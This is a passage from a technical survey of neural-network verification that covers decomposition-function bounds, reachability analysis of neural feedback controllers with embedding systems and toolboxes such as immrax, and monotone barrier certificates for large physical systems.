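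On small networks, the method usually gave tighter bounds than IBP and sometimes tighter bounds than CROWN. There was no CROWN result for SiLU because CROWN could not handle non-monotone activation functions. Meyer extended IBP to handle them, and the new method's bounds were at least as tight as IBP's in every test, although this is not guaranteed.

The results on large networks are much less favourable than the 100% figures suggest. The method's bounds were always exactly as tight as IBP's, so the extra computation gained nothing. On ReLU networks, the method took about 33 milliseconds per neuron, compared with 0.016 for IBP. With tanh, most of the ties with CROWN probably arose because the outputs had saturated. With ELU, CROWN returned no result on any network. The method was strictly tighter than VeriNet on 79% of the ELU networks, but IBP would have been too, in about a two-thousandth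 of the time.

The contrast with the digit networks suggests that the method needs many derivatives to keep one sign. In a deep network with random weights and a fairly large box, almost every derivative interval is likely to contain both positive and negative values, and the error terms then add up over hundreds of inputs.

### Uncertain weights

The formula also applies when the network's weights and biases are uncertain. Meyer (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks with Uncertain Parameters*, lets each weight and bias range over its own interval and treats them all as extra inputs. The derivative of a neuron's input with respect to one of its weights is the value that the weight multiplies, which already has bounds, and the derivative with respect to the bias is 1. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged. The resulting bounds hold for every network whose weights and biases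 lie in these intervals, which could help keep a network safe during training or find a small repair for an unsafe one.

Suppose c in the worked example is only known to be in [1, 1.5]. The derivative with respect to c is −ReLU(x1 − x2), which is in [−1, 0], so f never increases as c increases. The lower bound therefore uses c = 1.5 and the upper bound uses c = 1. The derivative intervals for x1 and x2 are again [−0.5, 1] and [1, 2.5], so the bounds are [0.5, 3.5]. IBP gives [−0.5, 3], and the intersection is [0.5, 3], which is the exact range over all inputs and values of c.

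Meyer found no existing method to compare with, so the paper also extends VeriNet's. VeriNet normally describes each neuron by a linear function of the inputs. When the weights vary too, this becomes a polynomial whose number of terms grows exponentially with depth. On ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer and random intervals inside [−1, 1] for every quantity, the average results were:

| Layers | Width, derivative method | Width, extended VeriNet | Time, derivative method | Time, extended VeriNet |
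|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 0.067 s | 0.79 s |
| 2 | 201 | 263 | 0.25 s | 368 s |
| 3 | 2,144 | out of memory | 0.64 s | – |
| 6 | 2,866,970 | – | 4.2 s | – |

The derivative method is more practical. Even for a SiLU network with ten layers of 100 neurons, it took 47 minutes and less than a gigabyte of memory. But the bounds widen about tenfold with each layer, which would make them too loose to verify most properties of a deep network. The true ranges also widen, since the outputs of 20 neurons with weights near 1 can add up. Meyer does not estimate these ranges, so it is unclear how much of the growth is due to loose bounds. Smaller uncertainties, such as those in network repair, would be a fairer test.

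### Tighter decomposition functions

Every function on a box has a decomposition function that gives its exact range, provided the range is bounded. For x ≤ y, let d(x, y) be the minimum of f over the box from x to y, and let d(y, x) be the maximum over the same box. Then [d(l, u), d(u, l)] is the true range by definition. The difficulty is that evaluating d means solving the original verification problem. As *On the mixed monotonicity of polynomial functions* (2023) notes, decomposition functions that can be evaluated are usually less tight. (*Tight Decomposition Functions for Continuous-Time Mixed-Monotone Systems with Disturbances* (2020) gives the corresponding construction for systems that change continuously.)

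The proof of the corner formula works whether we treat input j as rising, with e_j = max(0, −a_j), or as falling, with e_j = max(0, b_j). Meyer's rule picks the smaller error term for each input. Khajenejad and Yong (2021), in *Tight Remainder-Form Decomposition Functions with Applications to Constrained Reachability*, try every combination of these choices and keep the best lower bound and the best upper bound, which may come from different combinations.

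In the worked example with c = 1.5, treating x1 as rising gives [0.5, 3.5], as before. If we treat it as falling, its error term is 1 and the corners are (1,0) and (0,1), where f equals 0.5 and 2. This gives [−0.5, 3]. Taking the tighter bound at each end gives the true range, [0.5, 3], without IBP.

Khajenejad and Yong prove that their bounds are never looser than those from the formula of Yang and colleagues, and that the error shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the box. However, if k derivatives can take both signs, there are 2^k combinations to try, which is too many for an image with hundreds of such pixels. Trying only some of them still gives valid bounds. Khajenejad and Yong tested the method on small dynamical systems, not on neural networks. They found that no method was tightest on every problem, and recommend intersecting the results of several. Some of the printed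 examples must contain errors, so the proofs are better evidence than they are. In one, a sum of ten cubic terms reaches 80 at (2,2,2), but the stated upper bound is 54.4.

### Comparison with current verifiers

There appears to be no published comparison of Meyer's algorithm with α-CROWN or other current verifiers. The closest is the 2026 study by Fingerhut and colleagues, who tested networks built and trained as a difference of two monotone parts. The table gives the width of the bounds divided by the width of the sampled range, averaged over five networks trained on a function of one variable. It also gives the time per input interval.

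| Method | 4 layers | 8 layers | Time, 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of monotone parts | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.21 ms |
| CROWN | 1.13 | 1.26 | 54 ms |
| α-CROWN | 1.002 | 1.002 | 4,330 ms |

α-CROWN was almost exact at both depths, but about 20,000 times slower than two corner evaluations at eight layers. These results favour mixed-monotone bounds only when training has made them tight. Meyer's algorithm has to work with whatever network it receives, and its computation is also far more expensive than two evaluations.

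Recent work on controllers combines these approaches. Jafarpour and colleagues use decomposition functions for the physical system and CROWN to bound the neural network. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) also uses algorithms that bound the network by affine functions.

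## Cooperative systems and networks in feedback loops

The bounds so far apply to a single evaluation of a network. A network that steers a vehicle runs repeatedly. Each output changes the vehicle's state, and the new state becomes the network's next input. To prove that the vehicle avoids an obstacle, we need to bound the reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle can reach from a given box of starting states. Order structure helps here too, but the condition on the derivatives is slightly different.

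### Cooperative systems

Consider a system whose state x changes at the rate x′ = f(x). The system is cooperative if the Jacobian of f has no negative entry off the diagonal, so that raising one state variable never lowers the rate of change of another. The diagonal entries, which describe each variable's effect on its own rate, may have any sign. For example, the system

x1′ = −2x1 + x2, x2′ = x1 − 2x2

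is cooperative, although f is not a monotone function.

The comparison theorem states that trajectories of a cooperative system keep their order: if x(0) ≤ y(0), then x(t) ≤ y(t) at every later time. For the order to break, some coordinate of x would have to catch up with the same coordinate of y and then overtake it. When the two coordinates meet, every other coordinate of y is still at least as high as that of x. Since raising the other variables never lowers this coordinate's rate, y rises at least as fast as x in this coordinate, and x cannot overtake. (If the two rates are equal, the full proof adds a small constant to y's rates and lets it shrink to zero.)

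The trajectories from the lower and upper corners of a box therefore enclose every trajectory that starts in the box. The bounds they give on each variable are exact at every moment because both corners belong to the box. If the example starts in [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the trajectories from the lower and upper corners are −e^(−t) and e^(−t) in both coordinates. After one unit of time, each variable ranges over [−e^(−1), e^(−1)], or about [−0.37, 0.37].

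Morris Hirsch developed much of this theory in a series of papers on competitive and cooperative differential equations, and Hal Smith set it out in the 1995 book *Monotone Dynamical Systems*. *Monotone Control Systems* (Angeli and Sontag, 2003) extended it to systems with inputs and outputs. If raising an input also never lowers any rate, the bounds can account for a disturbance of known range by using its lowest value for the lower trajectory and its highest value for the upper one.

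The diagonal entries can be unconstrained only because time is continuous, so one trajectory has to meet another before passing it. In discrete time, a state can jump past another in a single step, so the update map preserves order only if it is nondecreasing in every variable, including the one being updated. Simulating the system with Euler's method replaces x with x + h·f(x) at each step, which in the example preserves order only if the step size h is at most 0.5.

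### The embedding system

Most systems are not cooperative. We can still bound their trajectories with an embedding system, which has twice as many variables and tracks a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the state:

- l_i changes at the lowest rate f_i takes on the face of the box where x_i = l_i.
- u_i changes at the highest rate f_i takes on the face where x_i = u_i.

Take x1′ = −x1 − x2 and x2′ = x1 − x2, starting in [0, 1] × [0, 1]. Raising x2 lowers the rate of x1, so this coupling is competitive. The embedding system is

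l1′ = −l1 − u2, u1′ = −u1 − l2,
l2′ = l1 − l2, u2′ = u1 − u2.

At the start, both bounds on x1 change at the rate −1 and both bounds on x2 at the rate 0.

When we compute the rate of a variable's bound, we fix the variable at that bound because a trajectory can only cross the lower bound on x1, for example, where x1 equals it. If we let x1 range over the whole interval [0, 1], its rate could be anywhere in [−2, 0], and the bounds would move apart at once. The lower bound on x1 uses the upper bound on x2 because the coupling is competitive, so the rate of x1 is lowest where x2 is highest. In a cooperative system no coupling is competitive, and the embedding system separates into two copies of the original, one for each corner.

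The embedding system is the continuous-time counterpart of the doubled network that carries out IBP, and it preserves order in the same sense. Shrinking a box cannot lower the minimum of f_i on a face or raise its maximum there, so a box that starts inside another stays inside it. A trajectory of the original system is a box of width zero that evolves by the same rules, so if it starts inside the initial box, it stays inside the moving one.

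*Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) proves that no other embedding system built from interval bounds on f gives tighter boxes than this one. Finding the exact minimum and maximum on each face is usually too hard, so programs use a decomposition function or other interval bounds instead.

The boxes can be too large even when the minima and maxima are exact. In the example, the widths w1 and w2 of the box follow w1′ = w2 − w1 and w2′ = w1 − w2. Both start at 1, so they stay at 1 forever. The true trajectories spiral towards the origin, so the square of starting states rotates as it shrinks. At time 1 the reachable set is 0.51 wide in each coordinate, and it continues to shrink towards a point, while the computed box settles at [−0.5, 0.5] × [−0.5, 0.5]. This overestimate is called the wrapping effect, and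 it occurs because the embedding system encloses the rotated square in an upright box at every moment and then also tracks the box's corners, which no trajectory reaches.

### A controller in the loop

Suppose that a network N observes the state and sets a control input, so that x′ = f(x, N(x)). The simplest method bounds the network's output over the current box and then lets the control input take any value in that range at every state, including the worst. It therefore ignores how a good controller pushes the state back when it strays.

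Jafarpour and colleagues show the consequences with a linear controller. They add a control input v to the cooperative system above:

x1′ = −2x1 + x2, x2′ = x1 − 2x2 + v, with v = −3x1 − 3x2.

The system is stable without the controller, which makes it settle faster. The task is to find a box [−a, a] × [−b, b] that no trajectory leaves. On the upper face for x1, the rate of x1 is at most −2a + b, so every method needs a to be at least b/2. The methods differ on the upper face for x2:

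| Treatment of the controller | Highest rate of x2 where x2 = b | Boxes proved safe |
|---|---|---|
| Any output from anywhere in the box | 4a + b | none |
| Only outputs possible on this face | 4a − 5b | a/b from 0.5 to 1.25 |
| Formula inserted into the system | 2a − 5b | a/b from 0.5 to 2.5 |

In the first row, the controller may respond to x2 = b as if x2 were −b, which pushes the state outwards. The bound 4a + b is always positive, so the method cannot prove any box safe. The second row applies the face rule to the controller as well, so the controller always contributes −3b and the method recovers part of the stabilising effect. But it still bounds the plant's term x1 and the controller's term −3x1 separately, so their sum can reach 4a. Inserting the formula first combines them into −2x1, which is at most 2a.

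The loss in the second row has the same cause as IBP's loss between two linear layers.

### Inserting linear bounds on the network

A neural controller has no simple formula to insert, but CROWN supplies the next best thing. For all x in the current box, it gives linear bounds

Cx + d ≤ N(x) ≤ C̄x + d̄.

Suppose the plant is linear, x′ = Ax + Bv, and the network's output v is at least Cx + d. If B has no negative entries, then x′ is at least (A + BC)x + Bd. For a negative entry of B, the lower bound on x′ uses the upper bound on the network. Jafarpour and colleagues add A and BC before separating the result into cooperative and competitive couplings. They prove that, for linear plants, the resulting boxes are never larger than those from bounding the plant and the controller separately on each face.

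For a nonlinear plant, interval bounds on the plant's derivatives replace A and B. These intervals widen as the box grows, so the advantage can disappear. In a test on a four-state vehicle model, whose controller had two hidden layers of 100 neurons, inserting linear bounds was more accurate over short periods but lost accuracy over longer ones. Intersecting the boxes from the two methods worked better than either alone. Varying the state variables one at a time when bounding the derivatives also helped considerably, with little extra computation.

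Boxes are attractive mainly because they are fast to compute. Jafarpour and colleagues computed reachable sets over 1.5 seconds for a line of vehicles moving in a plane, each with four state variables. They compared their two methods with POLAR and JuliaReach, which represent reachable sets with polynomials and other shapes richer than boxes. The table gives running times in seconds.

| Vehicles | State variables | Separate bounds on each face | Linear bounds inserted | POLAR | JuliaReach |
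|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 9.4 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 14 | 13 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 43 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 316 | failed |
| 50 | 200 | 2.4 | 46 | 4,256 | failed |

POLAR and JuliaReach even had an easier version of the problem, without disturbances or acceleration limits. However, only the leading vehicle had a neural controller, which took four inputs, and the other vehicles followed it using a fixed formula. The experiment therefore shows how the methods scale with the size of the plant, not the size of the network.

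The speed advantage was less consistent on three benchmarks from a 2022 competition. Jafarpour and colleagues verified a spacecraft docking controller from four sets of starting states in 0.24 seconds, while POLAR took 44 seconds. For a cart stabilised by a rotating weight, they took 5.6 seconds and POLAR took 0.14. To get tight enough bounds on the cart, they also had to track the sum and difference of two state variables, which cuts corners off the box. They could not verify the competition's other benchmarks because the excess in the boxes built up over the long time horizons.

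### Splitting the initial box

The wrapping effect adds less error when the boxes are smaller. In the spiralling example, we can divide the initial square into 16 squares of side 0.25 and track each one separately. Each box keeps its width of 0.25, but the centres move closer together. At time 1 the 16 boxes together span 0.63 in each coordinate, compared with 1 for a single box and 0.51 for the true set.

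Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, decide when and where to split by measuring how fast each box grows. Their method rests on a bound on the error, which is the largest distance between a true trajectory and the computed bounds around it. If there are no disturbances, the error at time t is at most

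e^(ct)·E + L·δ·(e^(ct) − 1)/c,

where E is the initial error, δ is the error in the bounds on the network, and L measures how strongly the control input affects the plant. The rate c comes from the embedding system's Jacobian. For each row, add the diagonal entry to the absolute values of the other entries, and take the largest total over all rows and all states in the region. If c is negative, the effect of the initial uncertainty dies away. In the spiralling example c = −1 + 1 = 0, which is why the box keeps its width.

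The algorithm processes one control period at a time. It runs the embedding system for a fraction of the period and extrapolates the growth of the box. If the predicted width exceeds a limit set by the user, the algorithm returns to the start of the period and halves the box in every dimension. It checks each box separately, so it splits only where and when the bounds are expanding.

Bounding the network usually takes the most computation, so the user can also set a depth beyond which smaller boxes reuse the network bounds of the box they came from. Further splitting then reduces E with little extra computation but leaves δ unchanged.

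Harapanahalli and colleagues compared their method with several other splitting methods on a discrete-time benchmark with two state variables, measuring the area of the final reachable set. The table shows each method's result at its more precise setting.

| Method | Time | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting guided by growth | 0.83 s | 0.0075 |
| The same bounds, uniform splitting at the start | 1.47 s | 0.0090 |
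| ReachLP, uniform splitting | 3.15 s | 0.010 |
| ReachLP, splitting guided by simulation | 2.16 s | 0.088 |
| ReachLipBnB, branch and bound | 3.68 s | 0.012 |

Growth-guided splitting is modestly more accurate than uniform splitting, and the advantage may not be stable. With the same algorithm, network and settings, Jafarpour and colleagues report an area of 0.0099 in 1.76 seconds. On the vehicle model, growth-guided splitting reduced the time from 4.27 to 3.33 seconds and the volume of the final box from 0.803 to 0.787.

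Halving a box in every dimension produces 16 smaller boxes for the vehicle but 4,096 for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, so this splitting suits systems with few state variables.

### The immrax toolbox

Separate boxes can run in parallel. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2024), in *immrax*, present a toolbox for the numerical library JAX that takes an ordinary program for f and replaces each basic operation with its interval version. It then builds the embedding system and can run many copies at once on a graphics processor. For the vehicle model, the times with Euler's method were:

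| Initial boxes | Earlier toolbox | immrax, ordinary processor | immrax, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 s | 0.011 s | 0.018 s |
| 81 | 3.4 s | 0.63 s | 0.031 s |
| 1,296 | 55.8 s | 11.1 s | 0.20 s |

JAX can also differentiate the bounds with respect to a controller's settings, so an optimiser can design the controller and its guarantee together. Harapanahalli and colleagues did this for a pendulum that must swing up to a target region even when its motor torque is off by up to 2%. After 148 seconds of preparation, the optimiser took 2.6 seconds to find a control sequence and a linear feedback rule. The computed box met the target constraints to within 0.00014.

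These bounds are not yet strictly proofs, because immrax does not account for rounding errors and the theorem concerns exact trajectories of the embedding system, which Euler's method only approximates. A rigorous program would have to bound both errors and enlarge the box to account for them.

### Boxes and richer sets

Set-based tools avoid much of the wrapping effect by using shapes that can rotate and bend with the system. A zonotope, such as a parallelogram, is a sum of line segments. A linear system maps one zonotope exactly to another, so a zonotope would represent the rotated square in the spiralling example without any excess. Polynomial zonotopes allow curved sides. A Taylor model describes the state as a polynomial in the initial state, with an interval for the remaining error. Unlike a box, all of these representations record how the state variables depend on one another.

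*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares immrax with three such tools on 12 benchmarks for systems with neural controllers, all on the same hardware. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, JuliaReach combines Taylor models with zonotopes, and CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with linear bounds on the network. Several benchmarks have more than one version. CORA and CROWN-Reach settled 21 versions each, though CORA settled one of them only for a smaller initial set. JuliaReach settled 15 and immrax six. The table gives times in seconds for five of those six.

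| Benchmark | immrax | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 0.12 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.49 |
| Cart with rotating weight, tanh output | 0.040 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 0.12 |
| Cart with rotating weight, sigmoid | 0.043 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 32.6 | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Single pendulum | 0.028 (refuted) | 4.1 | 0.65 | 4.1 |

Immrax's times look better than they would in a like-for-like comparison, for two reasons. First, it used the box method only for cruise control. For the other benchmarks it used a newer method that tracks polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides at any angle. Second, its runs used a controller that responds continuously, while the benchmarks specify one that samples the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between.

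The second difference can change the verification result. With continuous feedback, the pendulum does not reach its safe range in time, so immrax refuted the property. The other three tools proved it for the sampled controller. For the sixth version, an attitude controller, Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as falsified in one place and verified in another.

The harder benchmarks show why richer set representations are worth the extra computation. The quadrotor has 12 state variables, and six of them start anywhere in [−0.4, 0.4]. CORA verified its controller in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial set into 1,024 parts and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking each starting interval by a factor of 100, and immrax has no result. No tool verified or falsified the docking benchmark for the full initial set.

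Verification time also depends heavily on how the controller was trained. For the navigation robot, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a conventionally trained controller but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states.

Boxes are therefore most useful for short horizons, plants with many state variables, and cases where the result is needed while the system is running. For long horizons and strongly rotating dynamics, their overestimate grows too quickly, and splitting compensates only in low dimensions. The controllers in the competition are small, with at most five hidden layers and a thousand neurons.

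### Implicit networks

An embedding system can also bound a network that does not control anything. An implicit network, or equilibrium network, has no fixed number of layers. For an input x, it finds a vector z that solves

z = ReLU(Wz + Vx + b).

This z is also an equilibrium of the system z′ = −z + ReLU(Wz + Vx + b), with x held constant. *Robustness Certificates for Implicit Neural Networks* bounds such networks using this kind of embedding.

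Split W into P − M as before, and let v_i be the lowest value of entry i of Vx + b over the input box. The lower bound on z_i then follows

l_i′ = −l_i + ReLU(W_ii l_i + Σ_(j≠i) (P_ij l_j − M_ij u_j) + v_i).

The upper bound uses the same formula with l and u swapped and the highest value in place of v_i. If W_ii + Σ_(j≠i) |W_ij| is below 1 in every row, both the original system and the embedding system settle at a single resting state from any starting point.

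Suppose the embedding system starts with both bounds equal to the true solution z for some input x in the box. The original system stays at z when it starts there, and the embedding system always encloses its trajectory, so the bounds still contain z when they come to rest. They come to rest at the same place for every x, so the resting bounds contain every possible output.

The face rule makes these bounds tighter than those from repeated IBP. For example, z = ReLU(x − 0.5z) with x in [0, 1] has the solution z = 2x/3, so the true range is [0, 2/3]. Applying IBP until the bounds stop changing computes the upper bound on z from the lower one, u = ReLU(1 − 0.5l), and gives [0, 1]. In the embedding system, the face rule computes the upper bound using z's own upper value, so it settles where u = ReLU(1 − 0.5u), which is 2/3, and the range is exact. With several neurons, terms with negative weights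 between different neurons still use the opposite bound, which can make the result loose.

### Neural differential equations

In a neural differential equation, or neural ODE, a network computes the rate of change of the state, x′ = g(x), and the output is the state after a fixed time. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) presents NNVODE, which extends an existing network verifier to neural ODEs and to models that combine them with other kinds of layer. They tested it on classifiers, controllers and models of physical systems. Meyer also cites a 2014 paper on neural ODEs whose weights are uncertain.

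The embedding system applies directly, with the network's bounds on each face supplying the rates. It can be exact even if the network is not monotone. Let the worked example with c = 1.5 set the rate of x1:

x1′ = f(x1, x2), x2′ = x1 − x2.

The system is cooperative because f never falls as x2 rises and x2′ never falls as x1 rises. The function f can fall as x1 rises, but this affects only the sign of a diagonal entry of the Jacobian, which cooperativity does not restrict. Because the system is cooperative, the trajectories from (0,0) and (1,1) give exact bounds on both variables over all starting states in the unit box.

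IBP also gives the right rates for this system, even though its lower bound on f over the whole box is loose. The lower bound on x1 depends only on the face where x1 = 0. Only x2 varies on that face, and all paths from x2 have the same sign, so IBP returns the exact range [1, 2]. The lower bound on x1 therefore initially rises at rate 1. IBP's upper bound of 3 on the opposite face is also exact.

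A designer could build a cooperative neural ODE by making each output of the network monotone in every input except its own, using any of the monotone architectures described earlier. This requirement is weaker than making the whole network monotone. An unconstrained neural ODE usually also has competitive couplings, which can make a single box as loose as in the spiralling example.

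## Monotone certificates and controllers for large physical systems

Tracking a box of states proves safety only up to the end of the simulation, and the box may become too wide to prove safety long before then. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that proves a system stays safe however long it runs. If the system preserves order, a monotone network can serve as the certificate, and checking it at a limited number of states proves safety for all states.

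### Barrier certificates

Consider a system that moves in steps from state x to state f(x, u), where u is a disturbance from a known range. Some states are starting states and others are unsafe. A barrier certificate is a function B with thresholds γ ≤ δ < η that satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ γ at every starting state.
- B(x) ≥ η at every unsafe state.
- If B(x) ≤ δ, then B(f(x, u)) ≤ δ for every disturbance u.

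B is at most δ at the start of every trajectory, and the third condition keeps it there after every step. B is above δ at every unsafe state, so no trajectory reaches one.

The third condition can be too strict, because B may rise for a few steps before it falls. A K-inductive certificate relaxes this condition by requiring B to be at most δ at the next state only when it was at most δ at all of the last K states. In return, the first condition must hold at the first K states of every trajectory. With K = 1, this is the ordinary definition.

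### Safety and monotone certificates

In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour study systems in which f never falls when the state or the disturbance rises. They also assume that every state above an unsafe state is unsafe. A limit on traffic density fits this assumption, but a requirement that temperature stay between two limits does not. They prove that, under these assumptions, a system is safe exactly when it has a monotone barrier certificate.

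Any barrier certificate proves safety, so only the converse needs proof. Suppose the system is safe, and let R be the set of states at or below some reachable state. Set B to γ inside R and η + 1 outside it.

- B is monotone, because every state below a member of R is also in R.
- Starting states are reachable, so B equals γ there.
- An unsafe state cannot be in R, because the reachable state above it would then be unsafe too.
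- If x is below a reachable state y, then f(x, u) is below f(y, u), which is also reachable. A step from R therefore stays in R.

This B depends on the reachable set, which we do not know. The theorem justifies searching only among monotone functions, but it does not supply one.

*Monotone Neural Barrier Certificates* (Jafarpour, Nadali and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed such certificates for K = 1, using networks with non-negative weights. It proved only that a monotone certificate implies safety and reported no experiments.

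### Checking cell corners

To check a monotone B, cover the state space with boxes, called cells, and test three things:

- B is at most γ at the upper corner of every cell that covers starting states.
- B is at least η at the lower corner of every cell that covers unsafe states.
- For every cell, if B is at most δ at the lower corner, it is also at most δ at the state that the upper corner moves to under the highest disturbance.

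The third test covers every state x in the cell. If B(x) ≤ δ, then B is also at most δ at the lower corner, so the test applies. The next state, f(x, u), is below the state that the upper corner moves to, so B is at most δ at f(x, u) too. The tests use f only at corners, so a simulator can supply the values without a formula for f. For larger K, the simulator runs for K steps from the corners.

The worked example with c = 1 can act as a certificate for a system that replaces x1 with x1/2 + x2/4 and x2 with x1/4 + x2/2. The system starts in [0, 0.2] × [0, 0.2], and states with x2 ≥ 0.8 are unsafe. On the unit box, the example equals B = 1 + x2 + min(x1, x2). With γ = 1.4, δ = 1.7 and η = 1.8, the first two tests pass because B(0.2, 0.2) = 1.4 and B(0, 0.8) = 1.8.

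For the third test, use the whole unit box as one cell. B is 1 at the lower corner, which never moves. One step takes the upper corner to (0.75, 0.75), where B is 2.5, so the test fails for K = 1. Four steps take it to about (0.32, 0.32), where B is 1.63, so the test passes for K = 4. Smaller cells can be used instead of a larger K, but this can require many more cells. For a road with two segments, Alavi and colleagues needed four cells with K = 100 and 103,000 cells with K = 1.

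### Max-Monotone Networks

The states where a monotone certificate is at most δ form a union of regions, each of which contains everything below some point y. A state belongs to the union if, for at least one y, none of its coordinates exceeds the matching coordinate of y. A maximum over coordinates can test one y, and a minimum over the points y can combine the tests. Max-Monotone Networks have a similar form:

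N(x) = min_j N_j(g_j(x)), with g_0(x) = max_i x_i and g_j(x) = max_k (W_j x + b_j)_k for j ≥ 1.

N is monotone because the matrices W_j have no negative entries and each N_j is a network of one variable with non-negative weights and a nondecreasing activation. The design extends Sill's min-max networks with the largest coordinate as a built-in feature and a small network after each maximum. Sill's grid argument also applies here, so these networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes.

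### Why zero loss is a proof

The training loss adds up the squared amounts by which the corner tests fail, so it is zero exactly when they all pass. Because N is monotone for any weights, passing at the corners proves the three conditions everywhere, and the trained network needs no separate verification. Liu and colleagues' penalty on negative derivatives gave no such guarantee, because it was applied only at sampled points. The proof assumes that the simulator is accurate and that rounding errors do not matter.

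If the loss does not reach zero, the algorithm tries larger values of K and then refines the cells in one of two ways. Splitting cuts each cell in two along its longest side, which doubles the number of cells. Shrinking, which keeps the number of cells fixed, searches along each edge from a cell's lower corner for a point p where N is already high, and adds a loss term that requires N(p) ≥ η. Every state above p then has a value above δ, so the third condition does not apply there and the algorithm can cut that part off the cell.

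Training may still fail. The approximation theorem covers continuous functions, but the certificate in the existence proof jumps between two values. The corner tests are also stricter than the original conditions. When the algorithm runs out of rounds, it reports failure, but this does not mean the system is unsafe.

### Results on large systems

Alavi and colleagues tested their method on Lotka–Volterra population models of increasing size, comparing it with Fossil 2.0, which learns from counterexamples, and a method that relies on slope bounds. With two species, their method took 5.2 seconds, Fossil took 47.5 and the slope-based method took 85.9. With three or more species, neither of the other methods produced a certificate within 12 hours, and the slope-based method ran out of memory with 50 or more. Alavi and colleagues' method took 10.1 seconds for 100 species.

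The larger tests, all on a laptop, gave these results:

| System | States | K | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway traffic | 1,000 | 50,000 | 151,001 | 542 s |
| Oscillators connected like a power grid | 13,659 | 2 | 13,666 | 787 s |
| Lotka–Volterra | 2,000 | 100 | 2,301 | 62 s |
| Ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA | 1,000 | 5,000 | 16,001 | 14,113 s |

For n state variables, every sample count equals 3K + n + 1. This matches the 3K + 1 states on three trajectories from cell corners, plus the lower corners of n unsafe cells. The unsafe corners need no simulation, so one pass takes 3K − 2 simulator steps, which is about 150,000 for the traffic model and four for the oscillators. The oscillator test also trains a controller, which changes the trajectories, so it has to repeat those steps during training.

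A theorem in the paper states that the number of simulator queries grows at most linearly with n if the number of cells does not depend on n, but that condition is false for these benchmarks. In the traffic model, a state is unsafe if any segment's density exceeds 40. A single cell cannot cover both the states where only segment 1 is congested and those where only segment 2 is, because its lower corner would then be a starting state. The unsafe set therefore needs at least n cells. The theorem also treats the largest K as fixed, which is false for the ribosome model. When that model grew from 500 sites to 1,000, K rose from 2,500 to 5,000, but the sample count still only doubled.

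### Shorter proofs for the same benchmarks

Order structure can prove safety without a neural network. Suppose a safe state z is above every starting state, and one step from z under the highest disturbance leads to a state at or below z. Then any state at or below z moves to a state at or below z, so the system stays at or below z forever. Checking the step from z takes one simulator query.

In the traffic model, every segment starts with a density of at most 5, and at most 7.5 vehicles enter the road per unit of time. In the state z, where every segment has density 10, each segment passes on 15(1 − e^(−0.7)) ≈ 7.55 vehicles, slightly more than can enter the road, so the first segment's density falls and the others stay at 10. This proves safety for a road of any length and makes max_i x_i a barrier certificate. Max-Monotone Networks have this function built in, which may explain why they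 succeeded on the traffic model while a plain non-negative network and an ordinary min-max network of similar size did not within 12 hours.

The oscillators start with phases of at most π/16 and become unsafe above π/8. If every phase is π/16 and the control input is zero, the oscillators exert no pull on each other and their phases stay constant. A controller that always applies zero input therefore keeps any number of oscillators safe. In general, when a higher input can only raise the state and only high states are unsafe, the lowest constant input is the safest choice. The method also requires a monotone controller, which can never lower the control input when the state rises, although corrective feedback normally does so.

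These results confirm that knowing the order structure helps a great deal, since neither of the other methods uses it. However, the neural certificate was unnecessary for the traffic and oscillator models. It should be more useful where no single state z works.

### When the plant is not monotone

The user must know in advance that the plant is monotone. Finitely many queries can reveal a violation but cannot rule one out, and a certificate that wrongly assumes monotonicity may be wrong. For the benchmarks, Alavi and colleagues derive monotonicity from formulas that the learning algorithm is not given. Their Lotka–Volterra models are monotone because no species harms another, a condition that excludes predator–prey models.

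They remark that the assumption loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a monotone one of higher dimension. A certificate for the embedding system proves the original safe, but a safe system may have an unsafe embedding. The spiralling system in the previous section is an example, though it runs in continuous time. Its variable x1 never falls below −0.33, while the embedding's lower bound on x1 falls below −0.5. If states with x1 ≤ −0.4 are unsafe, the original system is safe but its embedding has no certificate. The theorem's "exactly when" therefore applies to the embedding, not to the original system.

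An embedding allows limits on both sides, because a box that touches an unsafe state still touches it after growing. But the embedding needs bounds on f over sets of states. A simulator that evaluates f at single states cannot provide these without more information, such as bounds on the derivatives. None of the experiments used an embedding.

### Monotone frequency controllers

In power-grid control, the controller's response to a measurement must be monotone, but the plant need not preserve order. The proof tracks energy instead of corners.

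A grid's frequency rises when supply exceeds demand and falls when supply is short. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, train a network at each bus, a connection point in the grid. The network measures the local frequency deviation ω_i and reduces the power that solar panels or batteries supply by u_i(ω_i). The grid model is

θ_i′ = ω_i,
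M_i ω_i′ = p_i − D_i ω_i − u_i(ω_i) − Σ_j B_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j),

where θ_i is the phase angle, M_i the inertia, p_i the net power supplied, D_i the damping and B_ij the strength of the line between two buses. This system is not cooperative, because raising θ_i lowers the rate of ω_i.

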